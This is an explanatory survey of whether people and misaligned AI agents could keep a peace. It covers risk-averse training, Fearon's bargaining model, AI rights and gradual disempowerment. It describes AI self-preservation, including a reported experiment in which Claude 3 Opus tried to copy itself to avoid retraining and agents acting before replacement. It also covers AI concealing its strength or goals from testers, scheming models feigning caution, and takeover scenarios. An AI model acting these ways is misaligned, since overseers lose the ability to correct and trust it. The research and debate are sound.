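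Even a very small preference for human survival could lead a machine to spare people. Suppose the machine values resources in proportion to the share it has, with having everything worth 1, and gives humanity's survival a value w on the same scale. It will spare people if w is greater than the share it has to give up. If it had to give up only the sunlight that reaches Earth, a w of one billionth would be enough.

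Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect a machine's preferences to be messy. Yudkowsky thinks the machine will probably have at least one preference that it can always satisfy further with more energy. Christiano thinks its preferences could easily include some regard for the civilisation that created it. Both could be right, in which case the machine might take almost everything but leave Earth its sunlight.

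But sparing people can require a larger sacrifice. Christiano estimates that keeping Earth habitable might delay a machine's expansion by about a month. This is trivial for a patient machine, but one whose gains lose 10% of their value each year would lose about 0.9% of all the value it expects, roughly 19 million times what it would lose by leaving people their sunlight. So impatience, which made the 50-year takeover unattractive, would also give a machine more reason not to protect people. A war between machines could have a similar effect. If sparing people lowered a machine's chance of beating a rival from 50% to 49%, it would lose 2% of the resources it expected to win. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, so his reply to Soares is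 only mildly reassuring.

Soares and Yudkowsky agree that slight concern for people would be enough to save them, but object that nobody knows how to produce it. In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky compares the task to making a computer run Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11. Designers would also have to specify what it means to care about people before they could give that concern a weight of one billionth.

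The comparison works well for a goal that programmers must write from scratch, but Christiano is talking about concern that might arise without anyone designing it. This seems more likely in a language model, which has learned detailed ideas of people and kindness from human writing, than in a machine that began without them. It is uncertain whether any of that concern would survive further training.

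Conflict also depends on what exactly the machine cares about. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans. But he compares such an AI to people who preserve a forest while changing whatever they find ugly or cruel in it, and expects it to replace humans with some improved imitation. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter suggested that people might live comfortably as pets but no longer influence the course of their civilisation. That would be much better than extinction, but without that influence it wouldn't be coexistence. A machine might use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive and still refuse to let them veto its plans.

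### Training agents to be cautious

Developers who can't be sure what an agent will want might still be able to influence how much it will risk to get more resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to be strongly risk-averse in resources, whatever else they want. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is a large part of why so few people try to take over the world.

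Their proposal uses a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, which means that an agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't change as it gets richer:

$$u(w) = 1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α measures how cautious it is. If α is 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and the whole universe is worth 1. The agent always prefers more, so it is not quite satiable, but a few hundred dollars almost satisfies it.

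Suppose this agent thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of winning it the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. On a scale where the universe is worth 1 to the agent, rebelling is worth 0.5. People offer it $394 to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. The $394 is worth just over 0.98 to it, so cooperating is worth just over 0.5, and it cooperates. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that, for an agent that discounts the future at 10% a year, the $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10¢ a day. An agent that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would demand more than half the universe to cooperate.

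More caution isn't always better, since an agent with a much higher α might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. But the acceptable range of α is wide. If α is 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for a superintelligence's work.

Thornley and MacAskill think this makes risk aversion easier to train than obedience, because developers can check a choice between two gambles with a formula but may struggle to tell whether a million lines of code follow their instructions. A machine that ended up wanting paperclips would also be tolerable if it were risk-averse enough about them. They conjecture that training such a machine to be cautious would have to affect its final goals. A rational machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible on average, and knew that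 twice the money buys twice the paperclips, would not be cautious with money. To become cautious, it would have to change what it wants, misjudge what money buys, or act against its own goals, and either of the last two would hurt its performance on other tasks. But it might instead learn to choose cautiously only when offered a gamble, much as the storeroom robot could learn to fetch blue boxes.

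Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to give a risk-averse character to four open models, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and gave them to one copy of each model, the teacher. A second copy, without the descriptions, answered questions drawn from 960 open-ended situations involving uncertainty. They then trained the second copy to bring its answers closer to the ones the teacher would have given.

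The researchers tested the models on choices between imaginary payments. A model with the intended degree of caution would take a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, because the gamble is worth about $38 to it. But it would choose a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5. In the standard test, the trained Gemma models did almost as well as their teachers, while the Qwen models improved much less.

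The results changed when the researchers altered the form of the test, for example by describing probabilities in words or by making the model act through a software tool. Averaged over four such changes, the best trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on questions like those in the standard test did so 46% to 57% of the time. With Gemma, direct training worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down every good bet in a set of close decisions.

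Describing what the agent was like ("I am risk-averse") worked better than giving it procedures to follow, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. Training also made all four models more inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, which the researchers hadn't intended. Developers may therefore be unable to adjust one feature of a goal without affecting others. The models' general knowledge barely changed, so this level of caution didn't make them noticeably less capable.

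### Objections to relying on caution or contentment

These experiments show that training can change a model's choices between imaginary sums of money, but they are weaker evidence about what it would do with a real chance to seize power. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, models had consistent preferences but didn't work any harder for the outcomes they preferred. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training models on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes up to $100,000, and report that in their first experiments caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous stakes. They admit that a huge gap remains between such tests and a real opportunity to take over the world. An ambitious, scheming model could also pretend to be cautious throughout. Thornley and MacAskill hope to avoid this by training caution early, before a model understands its situation, and note that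 researchers have made GPT-4o risk-averse with just 32 examples. But later training might remove this caution just as quickly.

A cautious agent can be dangerous if it fears something worse than losing its wages. The utility function above can never exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. Losing $500 the agent doesn't have would lower its utility to about −147, so it would refuse a gamble with even a 1% chance of that loss, however large the prize. Thornley and MacAskill consider a machine that applies the same caution to human welfare. It might refuse to do something that would almost certainly make people much better off, because of a tiny risk of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a fate worse than extinction, so it is incompatible with people even though it gives their welfare a great deal of weight.

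Payment would restrain such an agent to some extent, because it could use the money to make a catastrophe less bad. If q is its probability of being able to do this when a catastrophe happens, it will tolerate instructions that multiply the risk by up to

$$k = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

For q = 50%, that is a factor of 2, and for q = 90%, a factor of 10. But when the original risk is very small, an instruction could easily multiply it by 1,000, and the agent would then obey only if q were at least 99.9%. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of caution with a goal of maximising welfare by any means.

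A contented agent may also be careless about what it creates, like the satisficer that leaves the insulin supply to a program that maximises it. Yudkowsky observes that the easiest course for a lazy person might be to build servants who aren't lazy. If the program took over the world but kept supplying insulin, the satisficer would lose nothing it cared about. To prevent this, developers would have to make a contented agent care how its successors behave, or stop it from building any.

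The most serious difficulty is that an agent with modest wants may still want to be certain of getting them, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. In the gamble, the satiable agent's 10% was secure. Suppose instead it thinks there is a 5% chance that people will take its share away and a 1% chance that a takeover would fail. It would then have a 95% chance of being fully satisfied if it kept the peace and a 99% chance if it fought, so it would fight. Thornley and MacAskill discuss a related worry, that a cautious machine that spent its wages on paperclips might want control of the world because events elsewhere could greatly affect how many paperclips there are in the long run. They think a slightly higher wage would outweigh this motive.

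Proponents of making agents cautious accept that caution won't restrain an agent that is nearly certain it could win a rebellion. They hope that weaker agents would have helped people by then, for example by revealing their real goals in return for payment or by researching how to make stronger agents safe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that cautious agents would never give people a warning, because they would behave well while a rebellion might fail and rebel only when nobody could stop them. The reply was that an agent paid to reveal its bad goals would provide a similar warning without the damage. That might work, though governments would probably take a failed rebellion more seriously than a confession in a laboratory.

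## Whether people and agents with different goals could keep a peace

A deal to pay an agent for revealing its bad goals works only if the agent expects people to pay. People with different goals make and keep deals every day. Two neighbours may belong to different religions and claim the same strip of land, yet still trade with each other and let a court decide the boundary. It helps that they are about equally strong, so a fight would hurt them both, and that the court is stronger than either. These conditions might not hold between people and a powerful artificial agent.

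### Why a deal usually exists

War destroys things both sides want, so they would do better to settle without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what prevents rational governments from settling.

His model also fits a dispute between people and an artificial agent. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the agent will win everything with probability p. Fighting will cost the agent c_A and people c_H, whoever wins. A fight is then worth p − c_A to the agent and 1 − p − c_H to people, so both prefer any deal that gives the agent a share x where

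$$p-c_A < x < p+c_H$$

| Agent's chance of winning | Cost of fighting to each side | Agent's share in a deal both prefer | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.989 to 0.991 | 0.009 to 0.011 |

In the second row, the agent can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a fight and people can expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Any split that gives the agent between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both than fighting.

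A deal is still possible in the last row, but people can keep at most 0.011. An agent that could make a final offer would leave them barely more than 0.009. Whether they could live on that depends on what the two sides are dividing. One per cent of the Sun's energy is about 20 million times what reaches Earth, but one per cent of the world's farmland would feed very few people.

The model measures each side's losses from war relative to what it would gain by winning. An agent with a satiable goal that already has enough would gain almost nothing, so even small losses would outweigh the gain.

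Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble. An agent that valued resources by the square of their amount would like to gamble, and might refuse every deal that people would accept. Suppose the two sides were evenly matched, and each lost a tenth of the value it placed on having all the resources if they fought. The agent would demand at least 63% of the resources, while people would rather fight than give up more than 60%.

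The two sides must also be able to divide what they both want. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one could have. But Fearon thinks two sides could divide most things through payments, side deals or lotteries, and notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts. An off switch seems indivisible, since people either can use it or can't, but they could agree to use it only with the consent of an independent panel.

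### Hidden strength

Two sides may fight even when a deal exists. One of Fearon's two main explanations is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to misrepresent them.

Suppose people think an agent is equally likely to be weak, with a 40% chance of winning a war, or strong, with an 80% chance. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it won, so a weak agent would accept 0.3 and a strong one would accept 0.7. If people offer 0.7, they keep 0.3 for certain. If they offer 0.3, they keep 0.7 when the agent is weak, but end up in a war worth 0.1 to them when it is strong. The average is 0.4, so people do better by making the low offer, even though it carries a 50% chance of war. A strong agent could announce its strength, but a weak one would make the same announcement to get the better offer.

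Sometimes a side conceals its strength instead. In a note, Fearon quotes a historian who suggests that Japan's army did this before the war with Russia began in 1904, which may be why many Russians held the army in contempt. An artificial agent might have an even better reason to seem weak, because people who knew how dangerous it was might switch it off.

People have an advantage that governments lack, since they can copy an agent, test the copies and examine their internal activity. But tests are less informative when the agent is trying to mislead the testers. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that threatening to retrain or delete agents with the wrong goals gives them a reason to hide those goals. She cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. In one setting, the model learned of planned retraining that conflicted with its values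 and had a chance to copy itself elsewhere. It tried to do so in 35–80% of runs, compared with only 0.5% when it had no information about the retraining.

Sekatskaya concludes that current models already value their own survival. But the experiment equally or better supports the narrower conclusion that this model was protecting particular values, such as concern for animals. In either case, threats could make it harder for people to find out what kind of agent they are bargaining with.

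### Promises that a growing agent has no reason to keep

Fearon's other main answer is that a side may have no reason to keep its promises. Suppose people and an agent will share resources worth 1 a year for ten years. This year the agent has a 30% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose a tenth of the ten-year total by fighting. From next year the agent will have a 99% chance of winning and would lose almost nothing by fighting, as in the last row of the earlier table.

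| | People's ten-year total | Agent's ten-year total |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 6 | 2 |
| A 70–30 split every year | 7 | 3 |
| A deal this year, then whatever the agent can demand | At most 1.1 | At least 8.9 |

Both sides would prefer the 70–30 split to a war. But next year the agent could demand nearly everything, and people would have to accept. Even if it gave them all of this year's resources to make up for that, they would get only about 1.1 in total. So people do better by attacking now, even though the agent has done nothing to them and would commit to the split if it could.

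The agent can also be the side that is losing power. If its developers plan to replace it with a stronger model, its best chance of achieving its goals may be to act before it is replaced. The developers could promise that the new model will look after the old one's projects, but the old model could not check this because it would no longer be running.

This problem would disappear if the agent could prove that it had changed its goals, as the paperclip machine did to win people's trust, or if somebody could punish whichever side broke the agreement. Courts can enforce agreements between neighbours, but governments have no authority above them to enforce theirs. Nobody could enforce an agreement between people and an agent strong enough to defeat every court and army, either.

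### Rights to own and trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could make peace more attractive by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. Companies already have these rights. The proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. It concerns systems that plan strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and might win a war against people but can't be sure to.

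Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If a system shares 40% of its company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts will help if the system resists. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such a system has reason to disempower people in general, because defeating the company wouldn't be enough. They represent the situation as a game in which a human "attack" can mean shutting the system down or retraining it.

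| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking earns it 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. As in Fearon's model, both sides would be better off with a different outcome, but neither can trust the other to stick to it.

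Salib and Goldstein point out that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. But the order is uncertain too. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,900 instead of 5,000, perhaps because defence was easier, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

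Simply making it illegal for AI systems to attack people wouldn't help much, in their view, because a system that already expects to lose everything has little to fear from punishment. A right not to be deleted might help, but only under some assumptions. Suppose people mostly use the AI system for their own purposes but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The system prefers this to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the system alone, which would get them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, giving the system even 1,000 leaves people with 2,999, less than they would get by leaving it alone. They would therefore leave it alone, and it would attack. People might also cancel the right later, because they give something up by respecting it.

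Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. A contract not to start a war would be useless, since the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But an AI system could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In the simplest version of the game, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent.

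Salib and Goldstein leave out the possibility that the agent cares less about later trades, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But sometimes no number of trades would be enough. An agent that discounted the future by 10% a year and made one trade a day would value all its future trades at about 10,400, so it would keep the peace. With one trade a week, it would value them at only about 1,500, even if they went on forever, and that would be too little to keep the peace. This may not matter much in practice, because Salib and Goldstein expect people and AI systems to make billions of trades.

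A more serious problem is that trade doesn't remove the reason to attack an opponent who is about to attack. If all future trades were worth 6,000 to each side, trading would be a side's better choice only if it was at least 50% confident that the other would trade too. If they were worth 14,000, 10% confidence would be enough. Contract rights can therefore make peace possible, and very valuable trade can preserve it despite a lot of suspicion, but enough suspicion could still lead to a war that neither side wants.

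There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in each case both groups were human, and neither could easily have replaced the other's work with machines.

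Rights could also make punishment more effective. If an AI system owned property it could use to pursue its goals, a court could fine it. This is a good reason to consider the proposal even for systems that would earn little from trade.

### When a person's work is worth less than her food

In Fearon's model, losing a trading partner is one of the costs of fighting. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of winning a war over resources worth 1. The war would cost it 0.001 directly, and it would also lose trade worth 0.1. People could then keep up to 0.111 of the resources, compared with 0.011 if there were no trade to lose. Trade protects people this way only while they have something to sell that the agent wants.

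Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true for longer than many expect, even if AI systems become better than people at every task. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose a machine earns 50 units an hour designing computer chips, and could do a human bookkeeper's daily work in 2.4 minutes. It could earn 2 units from chips in that time, so it gains by hiring the bookkeeper for anything less than 2 units a day.

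But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that she can live on her wages. Suppose the agent could earn 50 units a day by covering the land that grows her food with solar panels. If it keeps her alive and employed instead, it gains at most 2 units and gives up 50. Farmers faced a similar choice when tractors replaced horses. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the land it took to grow their hay.

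The result depends on who owns the land. If it belongs to her and the law protects her, she can rent it to the agent for nearly 50 units a day and may become rich, provided she can buy food elsewhere. If she owns nothing, she earns 2 units, can't outbid the agent for the land, and could starve without anyone breaking the law.

Property rights would protect the landowner only if the agent respected them. The agent would gain 50 units a day by taking her land and lose at most 2 from trade, so trade alone would not deter it. A fine of more than 48 units a day would, but only if some institution could collect it from an agent stronger than people. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an attacker collects 5,000 and play ends. An agent would have much more to gain if it could keep earning from the land it had taken and build machines to do the work people used to do.

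### Institutions instead of shared values

If trade alone can't keep the peace, perhaps institutions can. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) argues that people live together because they have norms about appropriate behaviour and ways to settle disputes, not because they agree about what is good. These norms differ from place to place. Haggling over a carpet is normal in some countries and rude in others, yet both have working markets.

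The paper responds to the charge of relativism by comparing society to a quilt, which needs sound stitching whatever the pattern on its patches. Even if norms vary, researchers can study which ways of learning norms and resolving conflicts keep disputes from escalating. This describes well how a diverse city works, and it would mean designers do not have to choose one correct set of values for every machine.

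People in such a city still have a lot in common. Nearly all of them fear injury and need food, and few could survive if everyone else turned against them. Prison can deter a thief because the thief doesn't want to be there. An agent with backup copies in twenty countries might not mind losing one of them, so an institution would have to find another penalty that mattered to the agent. Norms can replace agreement about final goals only if breaking them leads to something the agent wants to avoid.

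Sekatskaya proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" between people and AI systems. She argues that threats can control an agent only if people remain stronger and better informed than it is, which they can't do with a superintelligence. Her contract would instead make deleting a digital agent a crime and give the agent ownership of its software and the computers it needs. In return, the agent would pay taxes and obey the law. People would extend these rights gradually as the two sides came to trust each other.

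She gives several reasons why an agent might keep to this contract. It might share some human values, which it would want to preserve. It would depend on people to run power grids and make computer chips, and a war could disrupt both. There would also be many AI systems, so if one tried to take over, the others would have a reason to help people stop it.

The last reason would address an important weakness in the idea of human courts for superhuman agents, because the agents enforcing the law would be as fast and clever as the ones breaking it. But a group of powerful agents could also keep peace among themselves at people's expense. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland between them instead of protecting it from each other. The attack on Hugging Face is not very reassuring, because hundreds of agents joined in. But those agents were working on the same kind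 of test for the same company, and rival systems with different goals might behave differently.

An agent's dependence on human workers would protect people while it lasted, but Sekatskaya accepts that robots might eventually do all the physical work. The agent could keep the contract until then and then break it. This is the same commitment problem as before, except that here the agent grows stronger through robots.

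The rights could also cause problems. If deletion is a crime and an agent owns its software, a hospital may be unable to correct a machine that turns out to aim for cheerful patients instead of healthy ones. An agent that copied itself a million times overnight might claim a million sets of computers. Sekatskaya leaves open how to count copies and which systems should qualify. She also says the contract can't guarantee peace, any more than human laws can.

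Her claim that permanent control is bound to fail is much less certain than she suggests. It assumes that AI systems will have hidden goals they want to protect from correction. A machine designed to stay uncertain about what people want, or to have no preference about when it shuts down, might have much less reason for conflict with people. If those designs fail, though, some kind of agreement may be the best option left.

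### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose their say over their own affairs even if everyone keeps the peace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could cause this without a hostile machine or a sudden leap in ability. As AI systems take over more of the work that society depends on, people would have less influence over society.

Fearon's model shows how people could end up with little control over the world without a single failed bargain. Suppose they start with 70% of all resources and a 70% chance of winning a conflict, and that fighting would cost them 10% of the total. Every year their chance of winning falls by one percentage point, and they give up another 1% of the total. In the first year they can accept 69% or start a fight worth 59%, so they accept. They face much the same choice every year, and after 60 years they have 10%.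 If the total had grown by 10% a year, they would also be more than 40 times richer than when they started, so they might be pleased with every bargain.

People who looked far enough ahead might refuse at the beginning, but there may be no one who can refuse on behalf of humanity. A firm buys a program that does its accounts more cheaply because its competitors have bought one, and a government office buys one to save money. *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes the danger to current trends and incentives like these, so making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

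*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path to a worse outcome. Companies use AI widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. Nobody intends this and no single system causes it. According to the paper, much of the protection is therefore likely to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, which testing individual systems can't do.

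The rights that might prevent a war could also make AI systems' share of wealth grow faster. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 20% a year, while people's grows by 3%. The AI systems would own half of everything after about 30 years and 99% after 60, entirely through legal trade. Salib and Goldstein think the worry that AI systems would use contract rights to become dangerously powerful is weaker than it seems, partly because the law could then impose duties on them too. A tax on AI systems' wealth could slow its growth, but people would have to introduce the tax while they still had the power to collect it.

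*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. The objection is fair, because millions of people who had lost their jobs might vote for strict limits on AI or stop buying the products that pay for its development. But they would have to act early enough. If people got steadily richer, as in the 60-year example, they might see no reason to protest until their votes and strikes no longer made much difference.

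People can lose economic importance without losing influence. Retired people produce little for the market, yet in many countries they vote in large numbers and politicians work hard to please them. Their influence depends on laws that count every vote equally, and on officials, police officers and soldiers who obey those laws and expect to grow old themselves. Artificial agents that had taken over these jobs would not expect to grow old, so they would lack that reason to protect retired people.
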